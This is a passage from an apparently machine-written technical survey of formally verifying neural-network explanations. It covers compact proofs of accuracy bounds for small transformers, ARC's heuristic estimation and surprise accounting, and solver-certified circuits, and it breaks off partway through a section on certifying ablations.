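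Gross and colleagues studied one model closely and then confirmed the pattern in all 151 models. The head attends more to larger tokens, whatever the query token is. Each increase of 1 in a token adds about 1.24 to its score, which the softmax turns into about 3.4 times as much attention. The head then copies what it attends to. For tokens above about 6, attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other. The exceptions hardly matter, because only about one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. Position and the direct path contribute little. When Gross and colleagues set EQKP to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

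So on the sequence 12, 31, 50, 20, the head puts almost all its attention on 50 and copies it. The difficult sequences contain two large numbers that are close in value. If 49 and 50 both occur, 49 gets nearly a third as much attention as 50.

### Brute force

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers. $Q$ is trivial because $C$ returns the accuracy by definition. The average bound is 0.9992, and Gross and colleagues estimate that the proof takes $2^{47}$ operations.

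That estimate looks high because it comes to about 8 million operations per sequence, while a direct count of the model's multiplications and additions gives roughly 65,000, or $2^{40}$ in total. The other proofs still require far fewer operations than this lower figure.

Gross told Filan that running every sequence takes only about a minute, so nobody needs a shorter proof for this model. But every extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which is $2^{70}$ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

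### The cubic proof

According to Gross, the next proof only needs the fact that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token. It treats everything else as error. The computation required then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length.

$C$ has to consider fewer sequences while preserving the connection between tokens and attention weights. The head's output is a weighted average, and the tokens determine the weights. If $C$ instead lets the weights vary freely, the worst case puts all the attention on the worst token. The largest number then has no effect on the head's output, the model gets every such case wrong, and the bound is 0%.

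Gross and colleagues do this with what they call pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three different tokens: the largest, the query token, and one other smaller token, which may occur more than once. The sequence 12, 31, 50, 20 is not pure, because 12 and 31 differ. Replacing either with a copy of the other gives two pure sequences:

- 12, 12, 50, 20
- 31, 31, 50, 20

For any wrong answer, changing 31 to 12 moves the difference between its logit and the logit of the right answer, 50, in one direction. Gross and colleagues prove that changing 12 to 31 always moves this difference in the other direction, so its value for the mixed sequence must lie between its values for the two pure ones. If no wrong answer has a higher logit than the right answer on either pure sequence, none can on the mixed one.

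This lets a few checks cover many sequences. Suppose the largest token is 50, the query token is 20, and two of the other three positions hold smaller tokens. There are 3 ways to place the smaller tokens and 50 choices for each, which gives 7,500 sequences. $C$ checks only the 50 pure cases. If the model is right on 48 of them, it must also be right on every sequence that draws both smaller tokens from those 48, which makes $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ sequences. $C$ counts the other 588 as wrong, even though the model may get many of them right. Over the whole domain, $C$ checks about 179,000 pure cases instead of 16.8 million sequences.

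Checking every token order would multiply the number of cases again, so $C$ uses pessimal ablation for position. It computes PVOU's contribution as if the head attended only to the most harmful position. For attention, Gross and colleagues prove that the worst order puts all copies of the smaller token in either the positions with the highest positional attention scores or those with the lowest. $C$ tries both and keeps the worse result. Using the worst case loses little accuracy because position hardly affects these models. $C$ also computes the five tables once and reuses them, so each case needs only a short softmax and a few sums.

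The cubic proof takes $2^{25}$ operations, about 34 million, and its average bound is 0.9531. It uses about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force by the published estimates, or about 33,000 times fewer by the direct count.

The same proof also works on longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The average bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, and the proofs ran in under two minutes. For 20 numbers, nobody could get a guarantee by brute force at all. (A sample put the average accuracy of those models at 99.5%, so the proof failed to certify about 11 points of it.)

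### The sub-cubic proof

A proof shorter than the cubic one can't loop over every combination of three tokens, so $C$ has to handle separately what the cubic proof handles together. To do this without making the bound vacuous, $C$ has to use more of the explanation.

One way to shorten the proof is to use the fact that attention falls quickly as tokens get smaller. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest token typically puts its logit at least 7 above any other. If a smaller token got equal attention, it could favour a wrong logit by about 43. A token one below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it could still contribute about 13, which is enough to change the answer. But a token three below could contribute only about 1.1, and a token four below about 0.3. Once the other tokens are a few steps below the largest, their exact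 values hardly affect the result.

$C$ therefore uses a minimum gap $g$ for each combination of largest token, query token and number of smaller tokens. If all the smaller tokens are at least $g$ below the largest, $C$ computes a worst case without checking which tokens they are. This worst case combines the attention of one token with the output of another, which no real sequence can do. $C$ counts any sequence with a smaller token inside the gap as wrong, which rules out about 6.9% of sequences in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. Gaps are usually between 1 and 5. The table of gaps is a certificate in the earlier sense, because the checker has to verify the gaps but not find them.

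Taking the worst cases of the head and the direct path separately also reduces computation, but it can loosen the bound. The head's contribution depends on the largest token and the direct path's on the query token, but both also depend on which wrong answer is being considered, so the two worst cases may be for different wrong answers. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness with what they call the mean+diff trick.

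As a small example with invented numbers, let $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$ be two contributions to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. $C$ must show that their sum is always positive without trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$.

| | $y = A$ | $y = B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ when $x = 1$ | 10 | 0 |
| $f$ when $x = 2$ | 11 | 2 |
| $g$ when $z = 1$ | −8 | 2 |
| $g$ when $z = 2$ | −7 | 3 |

The smallest possible sum is 2, so the right answer always wins. The quick method adds the smallest $f$ to the smallest $g$ and gets $0 + (-8) = -8$, which is too low to prove this. It uses $f$ at $y = B$ and $g$ at $y = A$, but $y$ can't be both at once.

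The trick is to average $f$ over $x$ first, because $f$ depends much more on $y$ than on $x$:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f + g] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)] \;+\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)]$$

The averages $\bar f$ are 10.5 at $A$ and 1 at $B$. Adding the smallest $g$ in each column gives 2.5 and 3, so the first term is 2.5. The most $f$ falls below its average is 1, at $B$. The bound is $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$, slightly below the true minimum of 2 but still positive.

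With 64 values for each variable, this takes two passes over 4,096 pairs instead of one over 262,144 triples. The inequality holds for any $f$ and $g$, so a mistaken belief about which variable matters can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

The sub-cubic proof takes $2^{21}$ operations, about 2 million, and its average bound is 0.702. Without the mean+diff trick, it takes about as many operations, but the bound drops to 0.349.

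### Replacing a table with one direction

So far $C$ has used the full attention table EQKE, which has 4,096 entries and comes from multiplying four matrices. According to the explanation, attention depends on the size of the token and not on the query, which suggests a much simpler table. In a rank-one matrix, the entry for query $q$ and token $k$ is a product $u_q v_k$, so 128 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. If $u_q$ is the same for every query and $v_k$ rises with the size of the token, the matrix matches the explanation exactly.

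A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. In these models the first piece of EQKE has an average size of about 7,800, and the second about 13. In the first piece, $u_q$ is nearly constant and $v_k$ rises steadily with the token, as the explanation predicts.

The remainder is small but not zero, and the proof has to bound it. Multiplying out the matrices would give its exact size, but that is the work the approximation was supposed to avoid. For a product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, Gross and colleagues use a cheaper inequality, the max row-diff trick:

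$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj}\big] \;\le\; \max_r \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{ki} - B_{kj})$$

Only differences within a row matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. $C$ finds the largest difference in each row of $B$ once, then reuses it for every row of $A$. $C$ handles the direct path similarly.

| Proof | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
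| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Rank-one attention | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| Rank-one attention, singular values only | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |

The "singular values only" versions leave out the max row-diff trick. For the direct path, the resulting bound is vacuous, certifying about 57 of 16.8 million sequences, most likely ones that repeat a single number four times. Approximating both the attention and the direct path gives the same vacuous bound without the trick and a bound of 0.610 with it.

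The models and the explanation are the same in all of these rows, and the direct path does contribute very little. The bound becomes vacuous because proving this takes too much compute, so a checker shouldn't treat a vacuous bound as evidence against the explanation behind it.

The low-rank proofs are also little or no shorter here. The computation they require grows more slowly with model size, but in these tiny models the extra computation needed to verify the decomposition cancels the reduction. Gross and colleagues also tried to bound the attention remainder without multiplying any of its matrices together. That lowered the average bound to 0.316, because worst-case errors grow from one matrix to the next.

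### Do shorter proofs use more understanding?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models. To measure how much understanding a proof uses, they defined its unexplained dimensionality as the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is right.

Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary table of $2^{30}$ numbers, with 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences. The cubic proof treats it as the five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4. That makes 12,800 entries, which Gross and colleagues round to $2^{14}$. The figure for the sub-cubic proof is about $2^{13}$, so the shorter proofs leave less unexplained.

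The correlation is real but somewhat weaker evidence than 102 strategies would suggest, because 100 of them are variants of the sub-cubic proof. The pattern within that family is unclear, since rank-one attention leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the basic sub-cubic proof ($2^{12}$) but takes slightly more operations. Part of the correlation also follows from the definition. If a proof treats part of the model as an arbitrary table, $C$ has to go through the table's entries, which increases both the unexplained dimensions and the number of operations. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive.

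The details of individual proofs are more persuasive. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with EVOU, the table that does the copying. They knew that it copies, but not how its component matrices combine to do so, and they found no way to bound it without multiplying the matrices out.

The proofs also showed that the direct path does much the same thing whatever the last token is, since replacing every row of EU with the average row hardly changed the bound. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into these models.

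### Do better explanations give tighter bounds?

Gross and colleagues compared explanations at a fixed proof length by using differences in how well the rank-one description fits the 151 models. The ratio of the first singular value of EQKE to the second, which measures the fit, averaged 620 with a standard deviation of 130. For proofs that rely on the rank-one approximation, models with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds.

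The trend was clearest when $C$ bounded the remainder by its largest singular value:

$$\text{tightness} \approx 0.00020 \times \text{ratio} + 0.44$$

On this line, a model one standard deviation above the average has a bound about 2.6 percentage points tighter. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between models, and for 22% to 42% in the four groups of models with longer sequences. As expected, the bound improves as the remainder shrinks. This is useful because a checker can judge the quality of an explanation from the bound, without asking anyone whether the explanation sounds right.

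A tighter bound indicates a better explanation only when the proofs are of similar length. Across all the strategies, those that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds, because a more compressed account of the model leaves out more detail. The sub-cubic proof's bound of 0.702 doesn't show that its explanation is worse than the one behind the cubic proof's 0.9531, since the sub-cubic proof is also much shorter. To rank two explanations, a checker should compare the bounds from proofs of equal length, or the lengths of proofs that reach the same bound.

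### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about accuracy, not the mechanism. A short proof of a good bound is evidence for the explanation behind it, because such a proof would be hard to find without real structure to exploit. But that inference is informal, and $Q$ doesn't prove it.

Sampling would be a simpler way to estimate average accuracy alone. The proof adds certainty and identifies groups of sequences on which the model can't fail. A checker who cares about a different distribution can reweight those groups and get a new bound without a new proof. The bound may be poor if the new distribution favours cases that $C$ did not verify, such as sequences whose two largest numbers are close together. Gross and colleagues also describe how to extend the method to upper bounds and to log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes.

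The proof doesn't fully cover the program that runs, because $Q$ is about real numbers and computers round every result to a floating-point number. A complete proof would need a bound $\varepsilon$ on the rounding error in $C$ and a bound $\varepsilon'$ on how much rounding changes the model's accuracy, and would then guarantee only $b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could supply both bounds, but left this to future work. Rounding probably matters only where two logits are nearly equal.

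The trusted base also includes $Q$ and the code for $C$. No proof assistant has checked $Q$, and for the sub-cubic proof the paper only sketches why the algorithm is sound. This model is small enough to compute its true accuracy by brute force, which gives a partial test, because the bound must never exceed that accuracy. But when the bound is 70% and the accuracy is 99.9%, a bug could inflate the bound by many points and still pass. A stricter test would be to list the sequences that $C$ counts as right and look for one that the model gets wrong.

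The other limits come from the setting. Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the difficulty of writing them the key bottleneck for larger models. Finding the largest of a few numbers is a toy task with an exactly defined right answer, which most uses of language models lack. The transformers also had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, so apart from the softmax, $C$ only had to bound matrix multiplication and addition.

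## Nonlinear layers and errors that add up

MLP layers are harder to bound than attention because they apply a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications. A checker can replace two consecutive matrix multiplications with a single one, but not if there is a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero) between them. The obvious way to find out what the layer does is to run it on every input, which a compact proof is supposed to avoid.

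### An MLP layer that computes an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) avoided this for one small model. The model takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. It is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, so most of the interesting computation happens in the 512 ReLU neurons of its MLP layer.

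Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the layer and what comes out. The model places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. The number $a$ goes at angle $ka$, where $k$ is one of a few frequencies. The model then averages the points for $a$ and $b$. The average lies in the direction $k(a+b)/2$, and it is closer to the centre when the two points are further apart. The MLP layer doubles this angle to $k(a+b)$. The logit for each possible answer $c$ is then roughly proportional to $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The evidence that the layer doubles the angle came from running every input, and nobody had explained how it does so.

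Yip and colleagues found the method in the weights. Each neuron has an input angle $\phi_i$, which determines the directions it responds to, and an output angle almost exactly twice as large. The input angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area is

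$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

which is the output the model needs.

To bound the error, the checker splits the ReLU into two halves, $x/2$ and $|x|/2$. The $x/2$ half is linear and easy to handle separately. For the $|x|/2$ half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2. Each rectangle has the right height at one point, so its error elsewhere is at most twice the distance from that point. The checker adds up these maximum errors, plus a term for output angles that aren't exactly double. The slope limit is the same for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass over the 512 neurons covers all inputs, whereas running all 3,481 pairs of numbers would take about 1.8 million neuron evaluations.

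| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 100% would be no better than estimating the integral as zero. These bounds are better than that, but still 11 to 16 times the actual error. Rectangles that are too tall in one place offset others that are too short, but the proof counts both as errors. Gross, a co-author, told Filan that the team knows which points the network uses but not why those points approximate the integral so well.

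The bounds also apply to the layer's output at one frequency, which is a weaker result than a certified accuracy for the whole model. They do generalize across models. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency for input and output. The integral fitted closely for 82% of the 358 frequencies used across those 100 models, with a median bound of 47%.

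Close analysis of the layer also exposed a gap in the accepted account of the model. Under that account, the logits should be weak when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is near the centre. A formula that included this weakness explained 86% of the variation in the logits, but one without it explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, twice the main one, which strengthens the right answer where the main signal fades.

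### Ranking rival explanations

According to Gross, the symmetry in this model inspired a study of a more general task, for which researchers had already published two conflicting explanations. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and has to output the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded from four lines of evidence that the network represents permutations as matrices and uses its ReLUs to multiply them. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up but concluded that each neuron helps to detect whether the combined permutation belongs to a certain set, such as the permutations that send the second object to fourth place.

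Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. In their explanation, each matrix permutes a small set of vectors. In the main case there are five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and the network needs one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The number of neurons needed explains why networks learn some kinds of matrix much more often than others of the same size. One common kind needs 25 neurons, while a rarer one needs 100.

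To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that certify accuracy. The program for their own explanation receives the weights and a label for each neuron, then works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Compute the margin by which its right answer beats the best wrong one. The idealised network is so symmetric that this margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough.
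3. Bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct only if the margin is larger than that distance.

Wrong labels can only lower the bound, because they produce an idealised network unlike the real one, which makes the distance in step 3 much larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 trained networks.

| Method | Average certified accuracy | Average time |
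|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Stander and colleagues' explanation | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The 50.4% is an average over networks with very different bounds: at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. The average bound was 91.7% among the 55 networks without such departures. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the bounds for the 45 networks with departures must have averaged close to 0%, so the bound identified the networks that the explanation doesn't fit.

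Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the network, similar to the ablation tests described earlier. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account cannot be right, and the results again supported it. A high bound is therefore much stronger evidence than those interventions.

As in the largest-of-four case, a vacuous bound is weak evidence against an explanation. The neurons in all the networks had the property that Stander and colleagues described, and Wu and colleagues concede that their program for that explanation may have given a looser bound than necessary. Wu and colleagues also wrote the programs for both explanations, and the comparison would be fairer if the supporters of each wrote their own.

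### How small leftovers produce a useless bound

Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the proof in these studies deals with error terms. An explanation covers the main pattern in each matrix and leaves behind many small numbers with no visible pattern, which Gross calls structureless noise. In the real network these numbers mostly cancel, but a short proof can't rely on that:

1. Multiplying matrices means adding up many products. Suppose there are 100, each either +1 or −1, with no pattern to the signs. Most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 10 in size.
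2. To confirm this, the checker has to do the sum. A shorter proof looks only at the sizes and assumes that all the signs agree, which gives 100.
3. The next matrix adds up 100 of these totals. The real result is typically about 100. The proof again assumes that the signs agree, but now starts from numbers that are ten times too large, and gets 10,000.

Each further multiplication makes the bound too large by another factor of ten. A talk on the project, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), gives real figures for a product of four matrices, again bounding the largest difference between two entries in the same row.

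| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the matrices and compare the entries | 1.8 (exact) |
| Multiply them all, then double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound every multiplication | 97 |

The last method takes the least compute, but its result is about 54 times the true value. This is why the proofs for the largest-of-four model lost so much accuracy when they avoided multiplying matrices. The error can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

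It also limits the most ambitious follow-up. In 2025 Gross described a plan for proofs about language models based on crosscoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations at all layers as combinations of a few "features" from a large set. The checker would run features through the model, singly and in pairs, instead of every text in the dataset. Gross expected that the bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as texts. The project therefore aimed to measure which pairs of features would add most to the error, to help identify what the explanation lacks. In the interview, Gross and Filan couldn't settle whether checking every pair would take less computation than brute force.

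### Multiplying exactly, or changing the model

The simplest remedy is to multiply the matrices exactly. Gross thinks this is practical even in large models, as long as no nonlinear function comes between the matrices. If one does, the checker has to consider every way the function might behave, which takes about as much work as running the model on every input.

Another remedy is to train the model a little more until the noise disappears. Projects that Gross was advising in 2025 were attempting this. It could work for noise that does nothing, but some noise comes from circuits the model needs for other purposes. For example, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a model can store many features with little interference. To prove that 10,000 such vectors are nearly perpendicular, the checker would have to compare about 50 million pairs. Gross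 suggests choosing the vectors by a rule instead, so that one argument covers them all.

A proof obtained this way applies only to the retrained model. Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about today's deployed models as they are, but sees no fundamental obstacle if developers are willing to change a model for some high-stakes use.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs, but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty of proving that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though people expect it because they know of no reason for any digit to appear more often than the others.

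ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise. A heuristic explanation starts from a presumption of independence, treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the 100 signs above, it would estimate a total near zero, give or take about 10. If someone shows that the signs all agree, the estimate changes to 100. ARC's heuristic explanation of the largest-of-four model gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

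The drawback for a checker is that omitting something from a heuristic explanation can push the estimate up or down, whereas omitting something from a compact proof can only weaken the bound. A builder who knows about a hidden weakness could therefore get a more favorable estimate by omitting it. The checker has to search for missing structure, much as the adversary does in causal scrubbing.

ARC measures the quality of a heuristic explanation by surprise accounting:

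$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts, in bits, the coincidences described in the explanation. The second measures how surprising the behaviour still is once we know them, where an event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs and a final gate that combines the results of its top and bottom halves. The circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits.

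| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to specify and saves barely more than that. But together with the last observation, it shows that the two halves always give opposite outputs, so at least one output must be true. Unlike the two estimates before it, the final explanation is a proof.

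The two terms correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound, but ARC can add them because both are in bits. A checker could therefore rank a short, rough explanation against a long, exact one, which it couldn't do with the bounds alone. Applying this to a real network would be harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a coincidence and how many bits to assign to it. In the example, ARC built the circuit itself and knew there was nothing else to find.

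### Predicting a network's output without running it

ARC has since tested this approach against sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and tried to estimate each network's average output over random inputs. Sampling does this by running the network on many inputs and averaging the outputs. Their algorithm calculates its estimate from the weights, without running the network.

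The algorithm works because each neuron in a wide network adds up many inputs, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve is centred on zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average after a ReLU is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. The algorithm starts from the known input distribution and approximates each layer's distribution from the previous layer's. It describes these distributions by their cumulants. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve.

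If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. To reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the best version takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, while sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$.

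They also tested ReLU networks of width 256. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It is also often slower in practice because nobody has seriously optimised the code for real hardware, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

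The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues changed the networks' last activation function so that each output neuron fired only when its input exceeded 3, then estimated how often that would happen. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, and its estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability for events as rare as one in 570,000. An event that rare would usually not occur in 5,695 runs, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero.

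But the theorem is about the average error over randomly drawn networks, and it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. The estimate can be too high or too low, so an estimate of 90% accuracy leaves open the possibility that the true accuracy is 89%, which a compact proof certifying at least 90% would rule out.

An example from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by one of ARC's researchers, shows how such an estimate could go wrong. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors, and 600 of the 1,000 we check do. Sampling would give an estimate of 60%. ARC's kind of estimator presumes 50% and treats the numbers as unrelated, so the 1,000 results don't affect its estimate for the unchecked numbers, and its overall estimate is 50.00001%. That is a much better answer for prime factors, but it could be badly wrong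 if the numbers were related in a way the estimator didn't account for. The essay says that such an estimator "could have terrible performance".

ARC is betting that whenever this happens, there is some structural reason that someone could give the estimator as information. This is ARC's no-coincidence principle, and *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes wide random networks as a test case for a formal version of it. ARC also conjectures that an estimator that reads the weights can always do at least as well as sampling if it has the right information about structure. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, that information is an input to an algorithm, so no human needs to understand it.

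ARC doesn't yet have an algorithm that handles trained networks, which, unlike random ones, have structure to point out. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. ARC is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but that contest is also about random networks.

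For trained networks, ARC plans to record structure as training creates it, partly because someone could disguise the finished weights so well that no feasible analysis would reveal how they work. To repeat such an estimate, a checker would need a trustworthy record of the training as well as the model.

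## Certifying a circuit with a solver

A solver takes a network and a formal claim about it, and either proves the claim or returns an input that violates it. Unlike a compact proof, this doesn't require somebody to work out, for each kind of model, which calculations the proof can skip. But computing time limits solvers to small networks, or to large ones simplified for the purpose.

### Searching for a counterexample

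Suppose a builder claims that a circuit's output stays within some tolerance of the model's output for every input in a region. The checker gives the solver equations for the model and the circuit, the limits of the region, and the negation of the claim, which is that the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance. If no input satisfies all three, the claim holds throughout the region, including for inputs that nobody has tried. If some input does, the solver returns it, and the checker can confirm the violation by running the model and the circuit once on that input.

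As a small invented example, let the model be

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.8)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1, and let the circuit keep only the first term. The builder claims that the outputs never differ by more than 0.01. The solver splits the problem according to whether the ReLU in the second term is on. When $x$ is at most 0.8, it is off and the outputs are equal. When $x$ is larger, they differ by $0.1(x - 0.8)$. This exceeds 0.01 once $x$ passes 0.9, so the solver might return $x = 0.95$. A builder who had tested only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would have seen a perfect match. With a tolerance of 0.05, neither case contains a violation, and the two cases together are a proof.

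Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the circuit is linear and easy to check, but $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ on/off combinations. Modern solvers rule out many combinations at once by bounding the output over a group of them, and they split a group only when the bound is too loose. The worst-case running time is still exponential, so a solver may run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample. A checker then has to treat the claim as unproved.

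An explanation can fit all the available data and still have counterexamples. Somani searched for a short program to describe a small circuit that chooses closing quotation marks. One program matched every example, but the solver found a three-token input (an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark) on which the circuit chose a single quote and the program chose a double one. The program's answer looks correct, but a program that describes a circuit has to reproduce the circuit's mistakes too.

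### A model and its circuit in one network

Solvers for neural networks normally take one network, whereas a claim about a circuit compares two. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, got around this by joining them. They put a copy of the circuit beside the model, feed both the same input, and hold everything outside the circuit at a constant, which was zero in their main experiments. The combined network outputs both sets of logits, so the claim becomes an ordinary statement about one network:

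$$\forall z \in Z:\quad |f_C(z) - f_M(z)| \le \delta$$

Here $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the logits that the circuit and the model give to the correct class. The region $Z$ contains every image that is within $\varepsilon$ of a given image at each pixel.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and tries each component in turn, removing it only if the solver proves the claim for what is left. A component stays if its query times out, so time-outs can make the circuit larger but not wrong.

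For comparison, they ran the same search with a weaker test that checked the claim only on three original images of the same class. They then used the solver to find out whether the finished circuits also held across the regions around those images. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the rest.

| Data | Components in the model | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held | Size of certified circuit | Time per certified circuit |
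|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, and finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

Part of this contrast comes from how the searches were designed. The certified circuits score 100% because their search rejects anything the solver can't prove, while the sampled circuits only had to match the model on three unaltered images. A search that also tried a few hundred altered images would probably have scored above 19.2% with little extra computation, though it could not have given a guarantee. The more informative result is that the guarantee added only about three components to the circuits for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

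Certifying a circuit over a larger region takes more neurons. When Hadad and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$, which sets the region's size, from 0.005 to 0.05 on MNIST, the share of sampled circuits that held fell from 46% to zero, and certified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. A circuit that large explains very little, even with a proof.

The results also depend on the measure. The main measure uses only the correct class's logit, so a certified circuit could match the model on that logit throughout the region and still rank another class first. On MNIST, 73% of sampled circuits met the requirement that the winning class keep half its original lead over the runner-up, but only 6% met the requirement that all ten logits stay within 4 of the model's.

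### Certifying the ablation as well

The first guarantee fixes the ablated parts at zero and varies the input. Hadad and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the input $x$ fixed and letting the ablated parts take any values that they have on some input $z$ in the region:

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad |f_C(x \mid \text{rest} = \text{its values on } z) - f_M(x)| \le \delta$$

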